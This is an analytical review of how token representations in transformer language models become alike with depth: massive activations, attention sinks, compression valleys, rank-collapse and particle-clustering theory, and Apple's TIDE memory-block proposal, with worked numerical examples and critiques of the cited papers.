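In each of the seven models tested, more than 98% of vocabulary entries produced massive activations when placed first. After normalisation, the states of different first tokens had cosine similarities close to 1, so the middle layers receive almost the same vector at that position whatever the token is. The token's other coordinates remain in the residual stream, however, and regain their normal relative size once the late block cancels the large values.

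A token with a nearly constant state also has a nearly constant key in each attention head. Many heads put much of their attention on such a token, called an attention sink, although it may matter little for the prediction. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that sinks consistently appear in the layers after massive activations begin, and concludes that the collapse of the first token's state causes the sinks.

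Sun and colleagues found that sinks can also form without massive activations. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with different kinds of normalisation. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better:

| Normalisation | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, on each block's input | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Also on each block's output | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
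| On outputs, queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh, which bounds each coordinate separately | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes another way to suppress massive activations while keeping the attention sinks, which is to weaken the gradients that pass through the attention values. Massive activations may well produce the sinks in standard models, but sinks can exist without them, and models without massive activations predict text equally well.

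### The compression valley

Skean and colleagues found that the prompt entropy of Pythia-410M falls sharply in the middle layers and recovers towards the top. This dip, the compression valley, deepened during training and was more pronounced in larger Pythia models, up to the largest they tested, which had 1 billion parameters. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout, and Mamba, which processes text without attention, had a much flatter curve. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) reports the same high-low-high pattern in newer models, with entropy recovering to a peak around layer 27 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 28 in Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

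Skean and colleagues interpret the valley as an information bottleneck, in which the model filters out redundant detail. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, give a simpler explanation. They calculate entropy from uncentred states with the first token included, and prove that a single state with a very large norm is enough to make the entropy low.

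Let M be the squared length of the first token's state, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and c = M/R. Let α be the average squared cosine between the other states and the first one, weighted by their squared lengths. The top eigenvalue is the largest total squared length that the states have along any single direction. Along the first state's own direction, that total is M + αR, so the top eigenvalue must be at least this large. Its share is therefore at least

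p = (c + α)/(c + 1)

The entropy is highest if the remaining share, 1 − p, is spread evenly over the other directions. With r non-zero eigenvalues and a high p, this gives

H ≤ −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) ln(r − 1)

For example, suppose a prompt has 100 tokens whose states are all at right angles to one another. The first state has length 1,000 and the other 99 have length 10. Then M is 1,000,000, R is 9,900 and α is 0. The top share is 0.990 and the effective rank is only 1.11, even though the other 99 states are as diverse as possible. Removing the single outlier, the first token, raises the effective rank to 99.

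Centring would not help here. It removes the part that all states share, as in the four-state example, but the average contains only a hundredth of the long state, so subtracting it would leave that state almost unchanged. The obvious remedy is to leave out the first token, or to scale all states to the same length before calculating the eigenvalues.

### Removing the massive activation

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured six models on 7,500 maths problems. The length of the first token's state grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 at the same depth at which entropy fell and sinks appeared. Across models, layer-to-layer changes in this length had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy, and of 0.58 with changes in the share of heads where the first token was a sink. They saw the same pattern in three models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, but tested those on only one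 prompt. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the measured entropy was almost equal to its theoretical limit.

To test the cause, they deleted, at the first token only, the feed-forward output that creates the massive activation. In Llama 3 8B, entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02, and the share of sink heads fell from 85–100% to zero. Pythia 410M also lost its compression but kept its sinks, which agrees with the finding that compression and sinks can exist separately.

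The size of the recovery is hard to judge because the text gives entropy in bits while the plots show normalised entropy. A rise from 0.02 to 0.5 increases the effective rank only from 1.01 to 1.41 if the values are in bits, but from 1.1 to 10 if they are fractions of the maximum for a 100-token prompt. Either way, the states would still be far from filling all available directions, so something other than the massive activation must also make them alike.

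Gemma 7B develops the same imbalance differently. Its first token's hidden state has a large norm from the start, and the model reduces the norms of the other tokens' states in the early layers, then increases them again near the output.

The massive activation does not directly explain why tokens become harder to read at similar depths, because a probe decodes one state at a time and most of those states belong to tokens after the first.

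### Compressed layers with useful embeddings

A low effective rank in the middle layers does not necessarily mean that information is gone, because these layers can still represent a text well. Skean and colleagues compared layers on 32 tasks that use a model's states as text embeddings, including classification, clustering and reranking. In nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2 to 16 percentage points on average depending on the model, and the best layer was often near the middle.

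Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the comparison on larger models and found the best results at 25–75% of the depth, within the compressed stretch. They got similar results when they trained linear classifiers on each layer to answer multiple-choice questions. With the logit lens, accuracy on the same questions stayed mostly flat until about halfway through the layers, then rose. The middle layers therefore contained information that a new linear classifier could use before the output head could.

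Both papers suggest that compression makes the middle layers useful by discarding irrelevant detail, but the evidence for this is weaker. Intermediate layers also beat the last layer in BERT and Mamba, which have no deep valley, so the effect does not require compression. If most of the valley comes from the length of one token's vector, it reveals little about what the model has discarded at the other positions. The top layers may do worse simply because they specialise in predicting the next token.

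Skean and colleagues show that prompt entropy responds to the text. As they replaced more of a prompt's tokens with copies of other tokens from the same prompt, entropy fell most in the middle layers. Replacing tokens with random ones from the vocabulary raised it, mainly in the early layers. So the measure partly reflects variety in the input, even though the first token can dominate it.

### Similar words that the model distinguishes

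*Prometheus Mind* (Wind, 2026) describes a memory system for Qwen3-4B. A classifier that had to match facts to relations could not tell "wife" from "brother", whose hidden states had a cosine similarity of 0.99. The similarity was 0.98 for "Paris" and "London" and 0.97 for "city" and "profession". The model still continued "My wife is" and "My brother is" differently, so it had kept the distinction somewhere. This alone does not show that the measured states contained it, because later positions may have picked it up from lower layers.

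Wind trained a small network to transform the hidden states so that their similarities matched those of the input embeddings. The average cosine similarity between different words fell from 0.98 to 0.09. The network received only the hidden states, and no function can turn identical vectors into different ones, so the hidden states must already have differed.

Wind also reports that three directions hold 86% of the variance among the relation words, and interprets this as structure that the words share. That interpretation is doubtful. If the raw states have cosines of at least 0.97, one direction must hold at least 97% of their total squared length, but Wind's top direction holds only 49%. The figures are consistent if the calculation centred the states first. Centring would have removed what the words share, so the three directions would describe how the words differ.

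Centring does not always make cosines informative. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, gave three chat models 30 invented personas and ran conversations of 15 turns. They took the hidden state just before each reply and tried to identify the persona from it. One method looked for the most similar states by cosine and the other was a linear probe. They scored both by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking:

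| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest states by cosine | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Cosine in the 10 highest-variance directions | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |
| Cosine in 10 directions taken from the probe | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |

The gap between cosine and probe remained after centring and other standard corrections. Part of it is expected because the probe learns from labelled examples which directions to use, while cosine treats all directions alike. On a test of sentiment in single sentences, the gap shrank from about 0.2 to between 0.03 and 0.09, and using the probe's directions gave no consistent improvement. Cosine therefore fails worse on some tasks than on others. In long conversations, topic and wording may vary much more than persona does.

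The second row of the table also shows why the directions with the most variance are a poor guide to the information in a state. Keeping only those directions made personas harder to find in all three models. It can also make the next token harder to predict, because a token's row in the output matrix need not line up with them. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, which puts them within a degree or so of a right angle. A direction can therefore hold a tiny share of the variance and still decide which token the model ranks first.

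## Why token representations become alike with depth

Every attention head outputs weighted averages, and averages of the same vectors tend to resemble one another. Theorists have therefore asked whether a deep enough transformer must make all its tokens alike. Tokens can become alike because their differences shrink, which destroys information, or because the part they share grows, which leaves the differences in place but makes them relatively small.

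### An averaging example

Suppose a prompt has two tokens with the states m + d and m − d, where m and d are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The states have a cosine similarity of 0. A head that attends equally to both positions outputs their average, m, at each. If this output replaces the states, they become identical after one layer, and no later layer can make them differ.

If a residual connection keeps the old states and the layer adds half the average to them, they become 1.5m + d and 1.5m − d. The difference between them is the same as before, but the shared part is 1.5 times as long. After 20 layers it has grown by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325, and the cosine is

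(3325² − 1) / (3325² + 1) ≈ 0.9999998

In exact arithmetic, no information is lost, because a linear map that extracts the component along d still gives +1 for one token and −1 for the other. Rounding can erase the difference if m and d are nonzero in the same coordinates. Near 3,325, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 16 apart, so a coordinate of 3,324 for one token and 3,326 for the other would round to 3,328 for both. If d has a nonzero coordinate where m is zero, the difference survives.

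The result also depends on where the model normalises. Older "post-norm" transformers normalise the sum of the old state and the layer's output. "Pre-norm" transformers, which include most current language models, normalise only the copy that each layer reads. If normalisation sets the length to 1, 20 layers give:

| Layer | Shared part | Difference part | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average replaces the state | 1 | 0 | 1 |
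| Residual connection, no normalisation | 3,325 | 1 | 0.9999998 |
| Residual connection, post-norm | 1.0 | 0.0003 | 0.9999998 |
| Residual connection, pre-norm | 10.5 | 1 | 0.982 |

With pre-norm, each layer averages vectors of length 1, so it adds at most 0.5 to the shared part, however long the hidden state vector already is. The shared part therefore grows steadily instead of exponentially.

### Attention without residual connections

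The best-known theorem on this subject covers the case in which averages replace the states. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, consider a transformer that consists only of attention layers. They subtract from all the states the single vector that fits them best, and measure the size r of what remains. If r is zero, all tokens have the same state. For layers with one head, they prove

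r after the layer ≤ c · (r before the layer)³, with c = 4β/√k

where β is a limit on the size of the layer's weights and k is the number of coordinates in a query or key. After L layers the bound contains r to the power 3ᴸ. The exponent itself grows exponentially, so they call the collapse "doubly exponential". With c = 1 and a starting value of 0.5, r is at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three.

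The cube comes from the way attention computes its weights:

1. Write each state as the common vector plus a deviation of size r. The score between two positions is then a sum of four products.
2. Softmax ignores any amount that is the same for all the keys a position attends to. The only remaining term that differs between positions is the product of two deviations, which has size r².
3. If that term were zero, all positions would use the same attention weights and get the same average. The averages therefore differ only because slightly different weights act on the deviations in the values, which contributes the third factor of r.

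Attention therefore mixes tokens faster the more alike they already are. Using several heads per layer multiplies c by the number of heads. Feed-forward blocks also multiply c, by the largest factor by which a block can stretch a difference, so they can slow the collapse.

The bound guarantees collapse only if cr² starts below 1. With c = 1 and a starting r of 2, for example, it allows r to rise to 8 and then 512. In practice, collapse is more widespread than the bound guarantees. Dong and colleagues removed the residual connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet and ran the models on 32 excerpts from Wikipedia biographies, each 128 tokens long. The token states rapidly became alike in all three models, with both initial and trained weights. The feed-forward layers did not seem to help prevent this, but their inputs were very different from those they had been trained on.

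### What residual connections and normalisation prevent

With residual connections, the final states are a sum over many paths. At each layer, a path either passes through one head or skips them all. The path that skips every layer carries the input through unchanged, and Dong and colleagues use it to prove that infinitely many settings of the weights keep r from shrinking at any depth. Their simplest example sets all the value matrices to zero, so attention adds nothing to the states. Collapse is therefore avoidable, but the proof doesn't show that trained models avoid it.

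In one set of experiments, small transformers were trained to memorise labels, sort letters and find convex hulls, and paths of different lengths were then tested separately. Paths through a single head reached more than 80% accuracy on memorisation, while long paths did little better than guessing. Short paths therefore carried most of the distinctions that these models needed.

Two more precise claims come from Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*. Both concern exact rank, the number of independent directions that the states span:

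- For almost every set of states whose rank is below the maximum, an attention layer with a residual connection raises the rank.
- Under mild conditions, layer normalisation leaves the "affine rank" unchanged. This is the number of directions that the differences between states span. If the normalisation has no learned offset, the ordinary rank is unchanged too.

Both claims allow states that are nearly alike. The two token states in the averaging example span two dimensions even when their cosine is 0.9999998.

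The claim about residual connections is also weaker than it sounds. Sets of states with less than the maximum rank already have measure zero among all possible sets, so "almost every" would allow every one of them to be an exception. At least one clearly is, the set in which all the states are identical. Attention then gives every position the same output, and adding that output to the states leaves them identical, so a residual connection that can preserve differences still cannot recreate them.

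The claim about affine rank fails for some states that meet its conditions. For example, three states on a straight line that does not pass through the origin have affine rank 1, but normalising them to equal length moves them onto an arc, where their affine rank is 2. The claim about ordinary rank does not have this problem.

Normalisation can still affect the outcome over many layers, because it changes the input to the next attention layer. Dong and colleagues concluded that it "plays no role". According to *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026), Wu and colleagues (a different team from Wu, Morris and Levine) refuted this by proving that attention with LayerNorm can settle at any rank from 1 to the maximum. Cirrincione adds that the same work proves exponential collapse for certain value matrices, so whether collapse occurs depends on the weights.

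Making each layer's contribution smaller also limits the growth of the shared part. In the averaging example without normalisation, dividing the strength of 0.5 by √20 reduces the growth over 20 layers from 3,325-fold to about 8-fold. With 100 layers and division by √100, the growth is about 130-fold, because every layer in this example adds to the same direction. Dividing by the number of layers instead keeps the growth below 1.65-fold at any depth.

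*Transforming Rank* (2026) argues that the placement of normalisation sets the balance between the residual connection and the layer's own contribution, and therefore the risk that gradients lose rank. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) traces the instability of deep post-norm models to rank collapse during training. This fits the example, in which only the post-norm version with a residual connection shrinks the difference itself.

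### Tokens as interacting particles

Another line of theory keeps the residual connection and treats depth as continuous time. In the model that Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, reviews, each token is a point xᵢ on a sphere, and normalisation keeps it there. The point moves according to

dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ

The weights wᵢⱼ are a softmax over β(xᵢ · xⱼ), so tokens that are close together attract each other most, and a larger β strengthens this effect. Pᵢ removes the part of the movement that would take the point off the sphere. The model has one head, no feed-forward part and no causal mask, and its query, key and value matrices are all the identity.

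In three or more dimensions, almost every starting arrangement ends with all the tokens at a single point, whatever β is. The proof uses an interaction energy that rises as tokens move together. Arrangements with several clusters can also be stationary, but they are unstable, and a random start converges to one with probability zero. If there are no more tokens than dimensions, a random start almost surely puts them all in one half of the sphere, and they converge exponentially fast. Other placements of the normalisation change the speed, but all lead to some clustering.

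This collapse is complete only at infinite depth. At any finite depth, running the equation backwards recovers the starting points, so in exact arithmetic the model loses no information.

Convergence can also be very slow. When β is large, tokens first gather in several clusters, which stay almost still for a long time before they merge. Physicists call such intermediate states metastable. *Quantifying Concentration Phenomena of Mean-Field Transformers in the Low-Temperature Regime* (2026) analyses an early phase that lasts for a time proportional to log β, and describes it as the most relevant phase for models with a limited number of layers.

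Whether tokens end up in a single cluster depends on the weights. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026) replaces the identity weight matrices with random ones and finds that two tokens may either merge or move to opposite points of the sphere.

Training can also move tokens out of a cluster. Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026), in *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, add a feed-forward part to a mean-field transformer model and train it with a penalty on large weights. Attention clusters the tokens without adding to the penalty, so the best feed-forward weights do little until the last layers, where they can move the tokens out of the cluster to reduce the loss. Isobe and colleagues also prove that one training step from a clustered state is enough to start this escape.

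The sequence of clustering, plateau and escape resembles the dip and recovery of entropy in trained language models. But the theory assumes fixed attention weights, adds random noise at every depth and describes only the distribution of states, not which state belongs to which token. Tokens could therefore spread out again near the output without recovering the distinctions they had in the prompt.

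### Two clusters under causal attention

Karagodin and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that causal attention, in which no token attends to later ones, causes token representations to form two clusters at opposite points of the sphere. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) prove a large part of this conjecture in *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*.

The first token attends only to itself, so the value matrix alone determines where it goes. It turns towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue or towards that eigenvector's opposite. Nguyen and colleagues show, one token at a time, that each later token ends up at one of the same two points if the largest eigenvalue is positive. This result generally fails if that eigenvalue is zero or negative.

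In this limit, a state can hold at most one bit of information, which is which of the two clusters it is in. Average cosine similarity would not reveal this collapse if the tokens were split evenly between them, as in the earlier example of the vectors v, v, −v and −v.

The proof allows any query and key matrices, and they may change with depth. The value matrix must be symmetric, with the same eigenvectors at every depth, and the model again has one head and no feed-forward part. Trained models meet none of these conditions exactly. Without them, tokens may stay between the two clusters if the preferred direction changes quickly from layer to layer. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to a ball on a hill whose top moves so fast that the ball stays near the middle instead of rolling down either side.

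### Heads that switch mixing off

A head can avoid mixing tokens even though its attention weights must sum to one. It can attend to a sink whose value vector is close to zero and so add almost nothing to the state. Alternatively, each position can attend only to itself, making the head act like a small feed-forward layer. In the averaging example without normalisation, a sink would leave the states unchanged, while positions attending to themselves at strength 0.5 would scale the shared part and the difference equally, so the cosine would stay at 0 in both cases.

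In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) ask when a transformer needs such heads. They use "oversmoothing" to mean tokens becoming too similar. They take one attention step, including its residual connection and normalisation, and gradually change the attention pattern from each token attending only to itself to a uniform average over all positions up to the current one.

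Whether denser attention makes tokens more alike depends on the matrix W, the product of the value and output matrices. It does if W tends to preserve the direction of the differences between tokens. It makes them less alike if W tends to reverse those differences and does so weakly enough relative to the residual connection, a condition that can never hold without a residual connection. In the averaging example, a strength of −0.5 instead of 0.5 would halve the shared part at every layer and leave the difference unchanged.

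Súkeník and colleagues then measured the heads of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B, GPT2-XL and Mistral-7B on 50 sequences. About half the heads satisfied the condition under which denser attention raises similarity, and few satisfied the opposite condition. In Llama-3-8B, W alone lowered the average cosine similarity, and the attention pattern raised it to slightly above its starting value. Replacing the learned pattern with a uniform average raised it much further. Learned attention patterns thus produce less similarity than uniform averaging would, at least over a single step that excludes the other heads and the feed-forward part.

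Sinks are much more common than self-attending heads. Self-attending heads, which put at least 40% of their attention on the current token, made up 6% of heads in GPT-2 Medium, 9.5% in Gemma 7B and 0.6% in Llama 3.1-8B. In Llama, they were more than a tenth of the heads that were not sinks, which implies that at least 94% of its heads were sinks by the same kind of threshold.

Training may favor sinks over having each token attend to itself because a sink needs smaller query and key weights. A sink takes only one strong direction in the weights, since every query has to match the same key, whereas a token that attends to itself has to match its own key better than any other. If the vectors for 100 tokens are all at right angles to each other, the penalty on the query and key weights is about ten times as high when each token attends to itself as it is for a sink.

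None of this shows that models develop sinks to keep tokens distinct. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the massive activation from Llama 3 8B, the sinks disappeared and the entropy of the states rose. If the sinks had been protecting tokens from mixing, the entropy should have fallen. However, the entropy measure mostly reflected the length of the first token's state vector, so the experiment does not settle the question.

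### Depth and context length

The collapse of token representations with depth is easy to confuse with the effects of a long prompt. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, Lee (2025) calls the first over-smoothing and the second over-squashing. Over-smoothing happens because repeated mixing between tokens makes their representations alike. Residual connections slow it by adding each token's own state back after every round of mixing. Over-squashing, which Barbero and colleagues studied in transformers, comes from prompt length rather than depth.

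A long context can also make tokens alike within a single layer. Cirrincione calls this rank collapse in width and credits its discovery to Nait Saada and colleagues (2024), who studied random attention matrices. The basic effect comes from averaging over many tokens. Suppose each value vector is a shared part plus an independent random part. If no position gets much more weight than the others, the random part of an average over n values shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With 100 times as many tokens, the head's output at each position differs from the shared part by only a tenth as much.

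The test for collapse with depth measures how similar the token representations of a fixed prompt are to each other at each layer, while the test for collapse in width keeps the layer fixed and lengthens the prompt. The convergence that Barbero and colleagues proved is between the last-token states of two different long prompts. Those states can become nearly equal even if the token representations within each prompt stay far apart.

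### Measurements in trained models

Rigollet illustrates clustering in a real network with ALBERT XLarge, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Histograms at layers 0, 5, 30 and 48 show more and more pairs of tokens with a cosine similarity near 1. But ALBERT XLarge normally applies its layer only 24 times, so the last two histograms come from depths it wasn't trained for.

A series of posts on the forum LessWrong tests the particle theory more broadly. *Part 1* covers four sizes of GPT-2, BERT and two sizes of ALBERT, on about nine prompts that include prose, source code and mathematical notation. For each layer, it reports the share of token pairs with a cosine above 0.9 and the effective rank. The most extreme values in three of the models were:

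| Model | Highest share of pairs above 0.9 | Lowest effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.87–0.97 | about 1.6 |
| ALBERT-base | about 1.0 | about 1.4 |
| ALBERT-xlarge, 48 repetitions | below 0.30 | above 55 |

The post also looks for long-lived clusters, and finds stretches of layers in which the pattern of similarities barely changes and most tokens keep the same nearest neighbour. In ALBERT-base, on one Wikipedia paragraph, a clustering algorithm tracked 287 groups of tokens over 48 repetitions. The groups lasted about 5 layers on average and up to 27, with about 57 mergers.

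Two predictions failed. In the simplest particle model the interaction energy can only rise, but it fell at some layer for every model and prompt, so some tokens moved apart. The post suggests that value matrices with negative eigenvalues may push them away from each other. The feed-forward parts could also be responsible, since the measurements compare states before and after whole layers, and in the theory of Isobe and colleagues these parts push tokens apart. The second failed prediction was that collapse is faster in higher dimensions. The wider ALBERT model collapsed more slowly, but a comparison of two models cannot show whether width was the reason.

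The evidence for long-lived clusters is weaker than the post implies by counting them as confirmed. The post defines how long clusters last by the share of close pairs alone, and the widths of the stable stretches are provisional. Its first measure of how much more slowly clusters merge than form was faulty, and corrected values were still missing. For GPT-2, the post sets aside the results on how attention follows the clusters, because a causal mask can produce the same pattern without any learned structure.

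It also reports that tokens do not cluster in an untrained ALBERT-base, and concludes that clustering is learned. But in later tests with random weights, tokens drew together faster than in trained models, as the theory of repeated averaging would suggest, so training appears to slow the collapse.

A more basic weakness of the share of close pairs is that it rises both when tokens form clusters and when all tokens gain a large shared component. Timkey and van Schijndel found that three coordinates produce almost all of the average similarity in the last layer of the same GPT-2 model. The massive activation of the first token could also lower the effective ranks if they were computed from states with unequal norms. Counting the close pairs again after subtracting the average state and leaving out the first token would show how much of the clustering in GPT-2 remains.

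## The argument that lost distinctions harm prediction

If token representations become too alike, the model's predictions could suffer. The argument that this happens has four steps:

1. Some pairs of different tokens get nearly equal hidden states.
2. Later layers cannot pull such a pair apart.
3. The model needs the difference between the two tokens to predict well.
4. The model therefore predicts worse than it could.

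Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed version of this argument in *TIDE*, a paper from Apple. They point out that a transformer looks up each token's index once, at the input, and every later layer has only the hidden states to work with. They propose a model that gives every layer access to the token's identity.

### Rare tokens

Training adjusts a token's row in the embedding table only when the token appears in the text. Jaiswal and colleagues estimate that in a run of 200 billion tokens, the rarest tokens appear about 1,660 times and the most common about 1.66 billion times. In their 1-billion-parameter baseline model, the rows of rare tokens were shorter than those of common tokens and kept shrinking during training. They conclude that the rare tokens' rows remain under-trained.

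The paper treats the two counts as numbers of gradient updates, which overstates the gap. With its example batch of 16,384 tokens, the run has about 12 million steps, and a row gets at most one update per step. The most common tokens therefore get about 7,000 times as many updates as the rarest, not a million times. The shrinking may also come partly from weight decay, which pulls a row towards zero even when its token does not appear.

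### Tokens that fit the same contexts

Two different tokens can also get similar states because they appear in similar contexts. For a tolerance δ, the "contextual collapse set" at layer ℓ contains every pair of tokens u and v with

‖h_u⁽ˡ⁾ − h_v⁽ˡ⁾‖ ≤ δ

where each state is an average over many contexts. Jaiswal and colleagues tested pairs such as "their" and "there", "1847" and "1849", and "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen" in template sentences that differed only in that token. In the baseline model, the distance between the two states stayed near zero through most layers and rose only in the last few. Pairs of numbers stayed fairly close even there.

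They then prove a limit on what a feed-forward block can do with such a pair. Suppose the block should produce outputs g(u) and g(v) that are C apart. Let L be the block's steepest slope, so that its outputs differ by at most L times the difference between its inputs. Then

larger of the two errors ≥ (C − Lδ)/2

For example, take C = 10, L = 20 and δ = 0.1. The block's two outputs can be at most 2 apart, but the targets are 10 apart. The two errors must therefore add up to at least 8, and one of them must be at least 4.

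A steeper block could do better, but Jaiswal and colleagues argue that it would also magnify every irrelevant change in its input and make training unstable. They conclude that later computation cannot recover a distinction once the middle layers erase it.

### Giving every layer the token again

TIDE adds K extra embedding tables, called memory blocks, to an ordinary transformer. At each position, the model proceeds as follows:

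1. It looks up the input token v in every table and normalises each row to get the vectors M₁(v) to M_K(v). It does this once, and all layers share the result.
2. In each layer, a small router uses the current hidden state to give each vector a weight αₖ. One further option, the "null bank", is a vector of zeros, which lets the router turn the memory off.
3. The layer adds the weighted sum of the vectors to the residual stream, alongside the output of the feed-forward block.

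The memory vectors depend only on the token, so the bound on the feed-forward block does not apply to them. Two tokens can get very different memory vectors even if their hidden states are identical.

Jaiswal and colleagues trained models with 750 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, not counting the memory. The table shows their perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and their average accuracy on eight tasks:

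| Model | Memory blocks | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750M | 0 | 5.63 | 59.7% |
| 750M | 8 | 5.18 | 60.7% |
| 1B | 0 | 5.19 | 61.4% |
| 1B | 2 | 4.97 | 62.6% |
| 1B | 8 | 4.89 | 63.0% |
| 1B | 24 | 4.60 | 63.7% |
| 3B | 0 | 4.00 | 67.2% |
| 3B | 8 | 3.86 | 68.3% |

The gains are consistent but uneven across tasks. In the 1B model with two blocks, about three-quarters of the average gain came from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.7%. In the 750M model, BoolQ accuracy fell slightly.

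The loss fell most for rare tokens. Jaiswal and colleagues divided the vocabulary into ten equal groups by frequency and compared the 1B baseline with the eight-block version. The loss was lower in the eight-block version by 0.704 nats for the rarest group and 0.068 nats for the most common. The router in the last layer also used the memory more for rare tokens, giving the null bank a weight of 0.53 for the rarest group and 0.89 for the most common.

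However, rare tokens contribute little to the overall improvement. The three rarest groups together make up less than 0.2% of the Wikipedia text used to define them, so even a large gain on those tokens barely changes the average loss. Most of the improvement in perplexity must come from more common tokens, which get plenty of training.

The paper explains the larger gain for rare tokens by proving that K tables receive K times as much total gradient as one. But the same factor applies to common tokens, so the ratio of rare-token gradient to common-token gradient stays the same. Each table row still gets an update only when its token appears.

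### Are the states really that close?

Jaiswal and colleagues measured raw distances between hidden states, which are hard to interpret without the states' lengths. If two states grow a hundredfold in length without changing direction, the distance between them also grows a hundredfold, but normalisation cancels this growth before the next layer.

Vector lengths grow with depth in many models, and von Strauss found that distances relative to length stayed roughly constant. The near-zero distances in the early layers may therefore be partly due to the vectors being short. Comparing them with distances between unrelated tokens would help, but the three categories contain only pairs chosen for their similarity.

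The same problem affects the evidence that TIDE reduces collapse. Pairs of hidden states were farther apart in TIDE than in the baseline, especially from the middle layers up. But adding a different vector for each token tends to increase the raw distance between states, and it can also increase their norms.

The late separation shows that the baseline had not erased the distinction. The sentences in each pair are identical before the token that differs, so if the two states at that token had become exactly equal in some layer, they would have stayed equal in every later layer.

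### Can later layers pull them apart?

The bound covers a single feed-forward block, but differences can grow over several layers. In the example above, a block with a slope of 20 can turn a difference of 0.1 into an output difference of 2. The residual connection adds this to the original difference, for a total of up to 2.1. If the next block has the same slope, its outputs can differ by up to 42, more than the 10 required. This ignores normalisation, which can make the effective slopes larger or smaller.

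A block can also respond strongly to changes in one direction and weakly to changes in others. It could then magnify the difference between "their" and "there" without magnifying every small change, so the claim that separating one pair must destabilise other inputs is too strong. Jaiswal and colleagues do not measure C, L or δ for any real pair, so they do not show that the bound ever prevents a trained model from making a useful distinction.

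One experiment suggests that layers can learn to separate very similar inputs. In *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, Bochkov (2026) used fixed codes in place of the input table in a model with about 1.7 billion parameters. Each of the 49,152 tokens gets a 16-bit binary number, repeated 128 times to fill the 2,048 coordinates. If one token's code has eight ones and another's has the same eight plus one more, their input vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.94.

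After training on 100 billion tokens, the models compared as follows:

| Input | HellaSwag | PIQA | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned table | 57.8% | 72.7% | 47.7% |
| Fixed codes | 52.4% | 70.5% | 42.8% |
| Fixed codes, scaled to equal length | 53.3% | 71.5% | 44.5% |

The model with fixed codes was somewhat less accurate, but it still learned to use the distinctions between them. Learned input vectors are therefore useful but not essential. The experiment is also relevant to rare tokens, because no token's input vector was trained. However, the output head still had a trainable row for every token, and Bochkov trained only one large model of each kind.

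### Does prediction need the difference?

The bound assumes that the two tokens need different outputs, which is not always true. Much the same words can follow "The treaty of 1847" and "The treaty of 1849". If the model has to repeat the year later, attention can still copy it from a lower layer at the position where it appeared. Jaiswal and colleagues report distances for the collapsed pairs but not prediction errors, so it is unclear whether the baseline does worse on them.

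Ignoring a distinction sometimes helps. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a memory that looks up short sequences of tokens in a large table. Before the lookup, Engram merges tokens that differ only in details such as capitalisation or a leading space, which reduces the vocabulary by 23%. In ablations, this merging was important for Engram's performance. The ordinary embedding table keeps the original tokens separate, so the model can still use the differences elsewhere.

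Some evidence suggests that similar embeddings slow learning. Gemma 3 has 99 vocabulary entries that its developers deliberately left unused. *To See the Unseen* (2026) reports that the embeddings of these tokens have an average cosine similarity of 0.78 in the smallest model tested, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In larger models, the similarity was 0.23 to 0.33. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on a reasoning task, it reached 90% accuracy after about 500 steps with adjectives or letters as symbols but needed about 5,000 with the unused tokens. The paper suggests collapse as a possible cause. Another possible cause is that the model had never learned to use these tokens. Either way, it did eventually learn to tell them apart.

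*On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) found that, across 100,000 text segments of 512 tokens each, the segments a model predicted better had final-layer states that were farther apart on average. The content of a text can affect both, so this correlation does not show that spreading the states improves prediction. Some models also improve as certain tokens grow more alike.

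### More parameters or repeated access?

TIDE's gains could come from its extra parameters alone. Each memory block holds 2,048 parameters for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary, or about 263 million in total. Eight blocks add 2.1 billion parameters to the 1B model, and 24 add 6.3 billion. The lookups need little computation, but the paper has no baseline with the same total number of parameters.

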